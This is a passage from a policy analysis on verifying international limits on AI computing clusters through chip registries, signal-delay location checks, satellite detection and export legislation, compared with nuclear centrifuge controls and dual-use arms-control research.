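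Export licenses don't show how many chips were delivered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None of them had shipped by then. Counting these approvals as deliveries would have raised the figure for China by almost 80 percent.

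### Chips are not H100-equivalents

The 20.2 million figure is a count of chips, some of which are many times more powerful than others. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations (a simple kind of arithmetic common in AI) each type of chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

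In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. This figure and the 20.2 million figure measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The H100-equivalent figure is lower because many older or smaller chips count for less than one H100.

The 20.2 million total is already out of date because the stock is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the computing power it shipped in the previous quarter. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per TPUv7, that is more than 800,000 chips, equal to about 4 percent of the earlier total.

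Inspectors would need to count both chips and H100-equivalents. They would need the number of chips because they track each one by its serial number, and H100-equivalents because a rule such as the proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents depends on computing power. A shortfall of 10,000 chips could mean 23,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are TPUv7s, and far fewer if they are old models. Keeping a separate balance for each chip model would avoid this confusion.

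### Knowing the owner but not the building

Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house roughly 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or only about 15 percent. At least 12 million chips therefore have a known owner but no identified location. Epoch AI found candidate sites through public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. It looked only for facilities large and visible enough to verify this way, so a government with more resources could locate more than 15 percent.

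The owner of the chips may not be their user either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models, but rent them from cloud companies. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates for five leading developers, which it described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Ownership records still give inspectors a useful starting point. If a company has bought 50,000 chips and its declared data centers hold 40,000, inspectors know whom to ask about the other 10,000.

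### A record for every chip

Governments could track individual chips through a central registry that records each chip's serial number, owner and location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended combining such a registry with electronic location checks. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warned that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had reliable information about what happened to exported chips.

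A chip registry is reliable only if it accurately records who holds each chip. The packaging plant would create an entry for each finished chip. At each later handover, both the sender and the recipient would report the serial numbers, so if a distributor reported sending 800 chips and a server builder reported receiving 792, someone would have to account for the other eight. Technicians would have to update the record whenever they replaced a faulty chip. As with scrapped dies, inspectors would want to see the remains of any chip that its owner declared broken.

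Inspectors could then visit data centers and ask to see a random sample of the registered chips. The table shows how many chips out of a million they would have to check for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

| Chips missing from 1 million | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 16 | about 171,000 |

The numbers assume that inspectors themselves choose which chips to check and that nobody can fool them with false labels, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Sampling can detect the loss of a large cluster with little effort, but it is nearly useless for detecting the loss of two servers.

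On-site inspections are expensive even for small samples. Avellar and Grunewald consider them effective but too labor-intensive to be routine. An auditor can instead direct a video tour of the site, which costs less but is easier for the operator to fake, possibly with AI. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking chips electronically first, and asking for a video tour or an inspection when something looks wrong. They also favor leaving much of the work to exporters and private auditors, because the export-control bureau BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. However, the United States has no system for accrediting such auditors.

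### What a signal's delay reveals

A satellite navigation receiver may not reliably locate a chip, because GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data center and smugglers can imitate them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Researchers have instead proposed locating a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message.

A trusted server at a known location, called a "landmark", sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends back the signed number. The landmark uses a matching public key to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is different each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

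No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip's distance from the landmark can be at most

distance ≤ (speed of light × response time) / 2,

or 150 kilometers for each millisecond.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometers from the landmark. Sanya, at the southern end of China's Hainan island, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere farther away. Any reply within about 13 milliseconds would rule out Sanya.

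The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber, cables rarely take the shortest route, and the chip needs time to sign the number. Inspectors should still calculate with the full speed of light, because a smuggler might use a faster radio link.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Malaysia could be made to seem to be in China, but not the reverse. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is close by, whereas a slow one may just mean that the network is busy. If the same chip always replies slowly to several landmarks, inspectors have a reason to visit.

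The method is less useful when a prohibited location is close to a permitted one. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point, so even with a landmark on Taiwan's coast, ruling out the Chinese mainland would require a reply within 0.9 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. An agreement that confined chips to monitored buildings would need much greater precision than export controls do. Even a reply after 0.1 milliseconds would only place the chip within 15 kilometers of the landmark, an area that may include many other buildings.

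Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle to verifying chips' locations. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The method uses a feature that modern AI chips already have for proving their identity, and developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The demonstration does not show how well the method would work on millions of chips whose owners may not want to cooperate.

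### Silent chips and stolen keys

A chip can respond to a delay check only if it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that these checks therefore reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, which is when several of the alleged diversions to China took place. Chips can also fail to respond for many innocent reasons. If 2 percent of a million registered chips are switched off, broken or in a warehouse on a given day, 20,000 chips will not respond, and a secret cluster of 10,000 could easily be among them.

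An operator can also disconnect a secret cluster from the internet so that it doesn't respond to location checks. The cluster can still run because chips exchange most of their data with each other during training. An agreement would therefore need a rule for chips that don't respond, such as requiring owners to reconnect each chip once a month or show it to an inspector. Inspectors could then act on a missing reply, but they would have to investigate many broken chips.

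The method also fails if someone copies the private key. A smuggler could ship the chip to China and leave a small computer with the key in Malaysia, where it would answer quickly in the chip's place. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose instead to recognize each chip by small differences in its hardware. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

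Supporters of location checks argue that even imperfect checks can discourage smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than protections built into the hardware, but points out that a large data center would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. If each chip has its own key and one skilled engineer needs a day to extract it, 16 chips would take about three weeks and 10,000 would take about 40 working years.

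### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could support such checks. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centers. On November 30, 2026, it said that some overseas AI cloud companies would have to use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

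The customer installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends information about the chips and servers to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool is neither a GPS device nor a remote off switch, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are in an authorized place.

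Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, though that total includes other companies' chips. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or punish customers who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

A customer who intends to divert chips has no reason to run the program honestly. The requirement may still help, because Nvidia can ask questions when a buyer's chips never appear in the system. But Nvidia profits from selling to these customers, and prosecutors in Taiwan have accused one of its managers of misleading its reviewers. Treaty inspectors would want to query the chips directly rather than rely on Nvidia's records.

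Nvidia also told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that authorities and the press had found only insignificant diversion of controlled American products, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Yet Epoch AI had counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known or alleged cases of diversion by the end of 2025.

### The Chip Security Act

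The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original Senate bill, which required "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

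The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account needs some caution, but the demonstration on H100s suggests that he is right about the basic technology.

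The bill would not necessarily bring delay checks into general use. In June, Foster's Republican cosponsor, Huizenga, proposed adding a version of it to the House's annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule, but it also accepts regular on-site audits, or statements from trusted companies that all their chips are accounted for. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any physical change to the chip. According to MIT Technology Review, signals are the hardest method to evade. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center in Washington, also found them the cheapest.

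Two optional provisions in Huizenga's text would be especially useful to inspectors. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, in effect a registry. It could also require companies to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, after a reasonable time for repairs. This would address the problem of chips that stop responding. The text excludes chips inside the United States, so other governments would learn nothing from it about American data centers.

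The Act had not become law by early December 2026. The Senate's version of the defense bill already included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group gave up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures, not necessarily this one, would pass.

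If passed, the Act would help officials find diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify that they have a license before connecting.

### When the forbidden cluster gets smaller

All these methods are easier to use against large clusters than small ones, but small clusters will matter more as algorithms and chips improve. Koopmanschap and Barten consider what would happen if an agreement had to lower its limit from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000, 1,000 or 100.

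In their view, tracking new chips from the factory would remain workable whatever the limit, because so few companies make the chips and their main components. If this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But that search would be much harder with a lower limit, because small clusters look like ordinary businesses. The table, based on their figures, shows what inspectors could look for.

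| Cluster, H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | No direct estimate |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

A 10-megawatt cluster stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of its building. The cluster needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, and just 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 100-chip cluster is harder to spot because 43 percent of American commercial buildings have the kind of air conditioning that would cool it. Electricity records do not help much in finding one either, because the United States has millions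 of commercial customers with similar electricity use.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts. Their evidence is a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program for recognizing data centers. The program found all the facilities above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

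The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. An operator could put the cooling equipment out of sight, generate electricity on site, or divide the chips among several buildings. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could spread them over 20 sites of 5,000, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to get easier with methods that need less communication between chips. They do not rule out that an operator could actively conceal a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

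Ten megawatts will not always correspond to 10,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and according to Epoch AI a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,000 H100s. If newer chips did the same work with half the energy, the site could hold 14,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from above. An agreement with a fixed limit on computing power would therefore become harder to verify by satellite as chips became more efficient.

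Tracking new chips is less certain to remain workable than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. They acknowledge that enforcement would cost more and that stealing enough chips in transit would become easier, but argue that there is no particular cluster size at which tracking stops working. This is true only if the system hardly ever loses a chip. If companies make 10 million AI chips a year and tracking fails for one in 1,000, 10,000 chips disappear each year. Collecting 100,000 this way would take ten years, but the first year's losses would be enough for ten clusters of 1,000 or 625 clusters of 16. If the limit on cluster size were lowered, inspectors would have to lower the failure rate in proportion.

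More money could achieve some of that reduction. Electronic checks can cover every chip instead of a sample, and stricter rules on chips that don't respond would leave fewer gaps. Searches for hidden clusters are harder to improve, because a small data center and a supermarket with the same rooftop equipment would look alike even in images from a more expensive satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore probably right that hidden chips are the harder problem, though tracking would also work less well as the limit fell.

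Their conclusion about new chips also depends on political conditions they do not analyze. They assume that governments would stop production at any factory inspectors could not monitor, but do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China would have to give inspectors access to SMIC's factories and Huawei's records, and a registry that covered only Nvidia's chips would miss the chips those two companies produce. They also leave out consumer graphics cards. These are less suitable for large clusters, but people buy them in ordinary shops, and a registry that included them would have to track millions of gamers' computers.

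## The items compared on five properties

An investigator would ideally track an item that only the forbidden activity requires, that a violator has to buy in bulk from a single maker, and that carries a permanent serial number. None of the goods in the nuclear and AI cases meets all these conditions. The table below rates six of them on the five properties. A property is rated "good" if it makes purchases easier to track and "poor" if it makes them harder, so an item with a huge civil market rates "poor" on civil demand. The ratings are judgments based on the cases. For the nuclear items, they assume a plant with 5,000 of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges, enough to make uranium for about one bomb a year.

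| Item | Specificity | Volume | Supplier concentration | Civil demand | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel, Grade 350 | Fair: few products need this strength, but some aircraft and missile parts do | Fair: about 10 tons for the bellows, which a buyer can split into small lots | Fair: probably few mills, but in several countries | Fair: steady trade in aerospace and tooling | Poor: machining removes any marking |
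| Finished rotor parts | Good: few other products combine the same strength, size and shape | Good: tens of thousands of tubes, bellows and end caps | Poor: many workshops can make them, including the buyer's own | Good: only enrichment plants need them | Poor: no foreign record if the buyer makes them at home |
| Ring magnets | Poor: ordinary strength, though exact dimensions can help | Fair: about 10,000, which is unremarkable for a loudspeaker maker | Poor: even tiny firms sell them | Poor: loudspeakers, motors and medical scanners use them | Poor: nobody follows such cheap parts individually |
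| AI accelerators | Fair: clearly for AI, but for any kind of AI | Fair: 10,000 chips fit in 1,250 servers, which one customer may order | Good at the foundry, poor among resellers | Poor: most buyers are ordinary businesses | Good if the records are honest: serial numbers and, in modern chips, private keys |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fair: mostly for AI chips, whoever uses them | Good: several stacks for every chip | Good: three makers | Poor: lawful AI chips need it too | Fair: inspectors can compare deliveries with finished chips |
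| EUV machines | Good: only makers of advanced chips need them | Poor: a small factory needs few, though each is hard to overlook | Good: one maker | Fair: all civil, but with few customers to check | Good: large, fixed in place and in need of service |

Rotor parts and AI chips are nearly opposite in what an official can learn from finding them. An official who finds 5,000 bellows of the right size knows roughly what they are for, but may not know who made them or how many more exist. With 5,000 AI chips, the official could look up every serial number and still not know what the owner plans to do with them. This is why investigators argued about the purpose of Iraq's tubes, while in the server cases they mostly had to find out where the goods had gone.

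A rotor tube is strong evidence of enrichment, but even it does not prove a violation, because a state may enrich uranium for its reactors. As with AI chips, whether the purchase breaks an agreement depends on what the owner has declared.

High-bandwidth memory and EUV machines rate best on supplier concentration, but tracking them mainly helps inspectors find out who can make AI chips. To learn who has the finished chips, inspectors would still have to track the chips themselves.

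### The smallest quantity that matters

Tracking an item works only if a violator needs enough of it for somebody to notice. For a uranium bomb, the amount can be calculated. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, assume that one weapon requires 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, of which 16 kilograms end up in the finished core. Producing this from natural uranium takes about 4,000 SWU. An IR-1 supplies about 0.8 SWU a year, so the plant needs

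4,000 / 0.8 = 5,000 machines running for a year.

Pakistan's P2 centrifuge has about 100 components. If the IR-1 has a similar number, the plant needs roughly 500,000 parts. Going by the proportions in the Iraqi and Iranian cases, these would include 10,000 each of bearings, end caps and ring magnets, 5,000 casings, and at least 5,000 bellows.

Experts disagree about some of these inputs. *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, an older analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that Iran's first centrifuges produced only about 0.5 SWU a year. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also uncertain. Acton writes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that the IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, and that critics think even a fairly unsophisticated builder could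 use less. Lincy and Milhollin cite experts who believe 7 kilograms would be enough for a moderately skilled team that accepted a slightly weaker explosion than the one at Hiroshima.

The starting material makes an even bigger difference. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, an earlier version of the same analysis, 6,104 IR-1s would need at least 2.3 months to turn reactor fuel into enough uranium for one bomb. That is as much work as about 1,170 machines do in a year. The table shows how each change affects the result, with the other assumptions unchanged.

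| Assumption | SWU for one weapon | Machines running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lincy and Milhollin's figures | 4,000 | 5,000 IR-1s |
| IR-1 output of 0.5 SWU | 4,000 | 8,000 IR-1s |
| The IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235 | about 5,600 | about 6,900 IR-1s |
| A core of 7 kilograms | about 1,750 | about 2,200 IR-1s |
| IR-6 machines, at 6.6 SWU each | 4,000 | about 600 IR-6s |
| Starting from reactor-grade uranium | about 940 | about 1,170 IR-1s |
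| Starting from 60 percent uranium | 96 | 120 IR-1s |

The last figure is small because most enrichment work goes into removing the bulk of the uranium-238 at the beginning. A plant has to process about 4.5 tons of natural uranium for one bomb, but only 33.6 kilograms if the uranium is already enriched to 60 percent. Iran's IR-6 machines usually run in cascades of 174. In theory, a single cascade could finish enriching those 33.6 kilograms for a bomb in about a month.

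A state with a hidden stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent may therefore have to buy almost nothing. Iran Watch argues that, after the attacks on Iran's known plants in June 2025, any new attempt to build weapons would probably use small undeclared sites. An analyst watching for orders of 10,000 bearings would miss such a site, especially if its builders used centrifuges they already had.

No comparable calculation gives a minimum for AI. Negotiators would have to choose a limit, such as 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, based on what they believed a cluster of that size could do. The next table compares these two sizes with the uranium plant, using Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The plant's power use is estimated from Wood and colleagues' figure of 160 watts per square meter, assuming one square meter per centrifuge.

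| | One bomb's uranium in a year | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines or chips | 5,000 IR-1s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| Goods to buy | about 500,000 parts | 1,250 servers | 12,500 servers |
| Share of a larger total | 69% of the IR-1s Iran had installed in May 2025 | under 0.07% of the world's AI computing capacity | under 0.7% |
| Electric power | about 0.8 MW | about 10 MW | about 100 MW |

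The third row gives a share of one country's machines but a share of the whole world's chips. Measured by enrichment capacity, one bomb would also take only a small share of the world's total. Lincy and Milhollin's estimates for Iran's two main plants add up to about 47,000 SWU a year, so the 4,000 SWU for one bomb is less than a tenth of what one country could do in a year. But the companies and state agencies that run large enrichment plants are few and well known, so an analyst can set aside their orders for parts. Lawful buyers of AI chips are harder to set aside because there are so many and new ones keep appearing.

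The cluster is easier to see from above than the centrifuge plant, since even the smaller cluster uses over ten times as much power. It is harder to notice in sales records, because a single ordinary-looking order could supply all 1,250 servers.

A nuclear weapons program and an AI developer could both get by with less equipment if they had more time. A thousand IR-1 centrifuges would take five years to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, while 5,000 would take one year, but the uranium would be just as useful. An AI developer with a tenth of the chips could train for ten times as long, but by then competitors might have much better models. A patient violator is therefore a more serious problem for nuclear inspectors than for an AI agreement, at least while AI keeps improving quickly.

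### How many alarms are real

Officials also need to know which orders to investigate. Suppose a fraction *p* of all orders is illicit. A warning sign catches a fraction *s* of those but also flags a fraction *f* of the honest orders. The share of alerts that are real is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The share of alerts that are real depends on how common illicit orders are in the market, as these invented numbers show. Suppose the warning sign flags 90 percent of illicit orders and 5 percent of honest ones. If one order in 20 is illicit, as might happen with a very specialized part, about 49 percent of alerts are real. If one in 2,000 is illicit, as might happen with AI servers, only about 0.9 percent are.

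In the first market, ten of the 200 orders are illicit. Officials catch nine of the ten and also investigate nine or ten innocent buyers. In the second market, the same ten illicit orders are among 20,000. Officials still catch nine, but they have to investigate about 1,000 innocent buyers.

A more sensitive warning sign would hardly help. Even if it flagged every illicit order in the larger market, only 1 percent of alerts would be real. For half of alerts to be real, officials would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.045 percent, or one false alarm per 2,200 honest orders.

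Officials could raise the share of alerts that are real by requiring several signs at once. If two independent checks each had the same rates and officials acted only when both raised an alert, about 14 percent of alerts in the larger market would be real. With three checks the share would be about 74 percent, but officials would miss 27 percent of the illicit orders. In practice, checks are rarely independent, because one deception can defeat several of them. For example, a buyer who sets up a shell company can pass three checks by giving it a false end-user certificate, address and business plan.

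A high share of false alarms is especially damaging when an agreement limits the number of inspections. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were necessary because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

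With seven visits a year and the invented rates above, inspectors who chose alerts at random would find three or four real violations a year in the specialized market, but one about every 16 years in the larger market. Daley points out that technical experts can measure how often an instrument raises a false alarm, but governments have to decide how much remaining doubt they can accept.

### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

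False alarms are common when lawful and unlawful users want the same goods. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe study how this overlap affects arms control. Nearly all military technology has some civil use, so the label "dual-use" is little help in predicting whether states can agree to limit a technology. Vaynman and Volpe therefore measure the overlap in two ways.

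The first property is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civil use. This depends on whether the two versions look different, whether developers follow different steps to build them, whether owners deploy them differently, and how long it would take to convert one into the other. If the two are hard to distinguish, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating.

Vaynman and Volpe then look at integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civil economy use the technology. A widely used technology is usually cheap and has many purposes. Inspecting it is risky for the host country because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others, or about valuable commercial products.

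The two measures give four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe compared these with the history of 24 weapon technologies, dividing some into periods because the technology had changed. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that avoid or restrict inspections |
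| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" with hardly any agreements |

A technology can become easier to distinguish from similar ones, as long-range missiles did from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of ballistic missiles. Both countries launched satellites and missiles with similar rockets from similar sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect the space program too, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still stood on open launch pads. The United States no longer asked for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

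By the late 1970s, armed forces relied on satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Several rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civil systems.

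Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so inspectors who visit an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military concern. In Vaynman and Volpe's view, this helps explain why states accepted IAEA inspections.

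Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see a much sharper line between civil and military nuclear technology. They argue that enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium have no peaceful purpose, while nothing similar separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. They overstate the nuclear contrast, since Acton notes that both materials have some civil uses and that several countries extract plutonium for energy. The difference between uranium enriched to 5 percent and uranium enriched to 90 percent is useful, but an inspector has to take a sample inside the plant to detect it. A sales record for 5,000 rotor tubes would not show which level the buyer wanted.

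Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they expect the signs of military use to be hidden in a system's code and AI to become part of so many weapons and products that states will not let foreign inspectors examine it. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they call proposals for an AI version of the IAEA "fundamentally flawed". They suggest instead that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

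The 2023 study's verdict does not directly apply to tracking chips. The study leaves out components such as microprocessors, as well as the means of producing weapons, so it does not test whether states could agree to limit AI chips or lithography machines. To check limits on large clusters, inspectors would only have to find out whether 10,000 chips were in a declared building and, for some rules, how much computing the owner had done with them. They could do this without separating military from civil AI.

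Vaynman and Volpe also claim in the 2025 chapter that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialized factories. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. As support, they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. DeepSeek's success is evidence against relying on export controls to deny China AI, but it does not show that inspectors would be unable to count chips.

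Their point about integration is stronger. A large cluster may serve a commercial laboratory, an intelligence agency and a military program at once. Daley, who uses their framework, places such clusters between missiles in silos and biotechnology, which Vaynman and Volpe put in the dead zone. A cluster's buildings and power supplies are visible, but inspectors who monitor its use could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and how a leading company organizes its research.

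Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether the owner is complying, and that let the owner check what inspectors have collected. He accepts that nobody yet knows whether this would work against a determined state. Even if it did, inspectors might learn more than intended by combining small pieces of permitted information. For example, a record of when chips are busy or broken could show how often a laboratory trains new models.

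### Is there an AI counterpart to enriched uranium?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, researchers who write on AI and defense, object to the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that nuclear controls work because bombs and reactors need plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can keep from most buyers. Economists call such goods excludable. Exporting countries can together control a technology only if they have something that nobody else can get, and Horowitz and Kahn think no ingredient of AI meets this condition.

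Horowitz and Kahn consider chips the closest equivalent but an inadequate one. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones. Developers are also finding ways to build better models with less computing power. If freely available models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, states will have less reason to collect large numbers of restricted chips. Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on bodies that set standards for particular industries, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

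A critic at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, similarly argues that counting and capping AI as if it were a class of weapons is a category error, because countries are really competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. But inspectors can count at least two of those inputs, computing hardware and chip factories, so the argument is a stronger objection to limits on AI applications than to limits on large clusters.

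The main reply to Horowitz and Kahn is that they chose the wrong nuclear counterpart for the AI chip. The right one is the centrifuge, which is also a manufactured machine. Enriched uranium has to be made rather than mined, and a state that cannot buy it must first build the equipment to make it. Natural uranium is much less scarce. The 4.5 tons needed for one bomb is less than 1 percent of the 950 tons of concentrate that Kazakhstan once proposed to sell Iran. Klyman and Piliero, who are otherwise skeptical of the nuclear comparison, also match chips with centrifuges.

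Centrifuges are not very excludable either. According to Acton, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all use designs based on technology illicitly acquired from the European company Urenco, and Brazil and India may too. About 110 states can make at least some of the dual-use components of nuclear facilities. Iran now relies less on imported materials, according to Iran Watch, and if Kemp is right, nearly any state could build a simple centrifuge without imported materials.

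By this standard, advanced chips are easier to control today than centrifuges ever were. Khan built a supply network around stolen blueprints, but a stolen chip design is of little use without a foundry that can manufacture it. Horowitz and Kahn are probably right that the chipmakers' lead is temporary, especially with regard to China, but a temporary lead can last a long time. Decades after Khan's theft, Acton counted only 14 states with enrichment plants. Advanced chipmaking may not stay rare for as long, because the commercial rewards are far greater.

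Smuggling is also a weaker objection to verification than to export controls, because an agreement could let China keep its chips as long as it accounted for them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists checking nationwide inventories of dual-use items as a problem that nuclear and AI treaties would probably share. The IAEA already faces this problem in Iran, where it has lost track of the centrifuges.

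The comparison with centrifuges answers only part of the objection. Physics determines how much separative work is needed to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iran can replace 5,000 IR-1s with about 600 IR-6s, but it still has to do about 4,000 SWU. In AI, better chips also reduce the number of machines needed, but better algorithms reduce the amount of computation too. If chips became four times as fast and algorithms four times as efficient, a developer could match an earlier result in the same time with one-sixteenth as many chips. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering a limit on clusters, while the IAEA can keep using the same 25-kilogram figure.

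Horowitz and Kahn add that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. A dispute over whether the limit should be 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore be harder to settle than a dispute over how much uranium a bomb needs. Experts' estimates for the uranium range from 7 to 25 kilograms, which is less than a fourfold difference, and engineering limits how much the true amount can vary.

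AI has no counterpart to the uranium itself, and this difference matters even more. Acton explains that, outside a reactor, the amount of each uranium isotope stays the same. All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must therefore either leave in the product and waste or still be inside. Inspectors can measure what enters and what leaves and look for a difference, so they have a second chance to discover cheating if they missed the purchase of the centrifuges.

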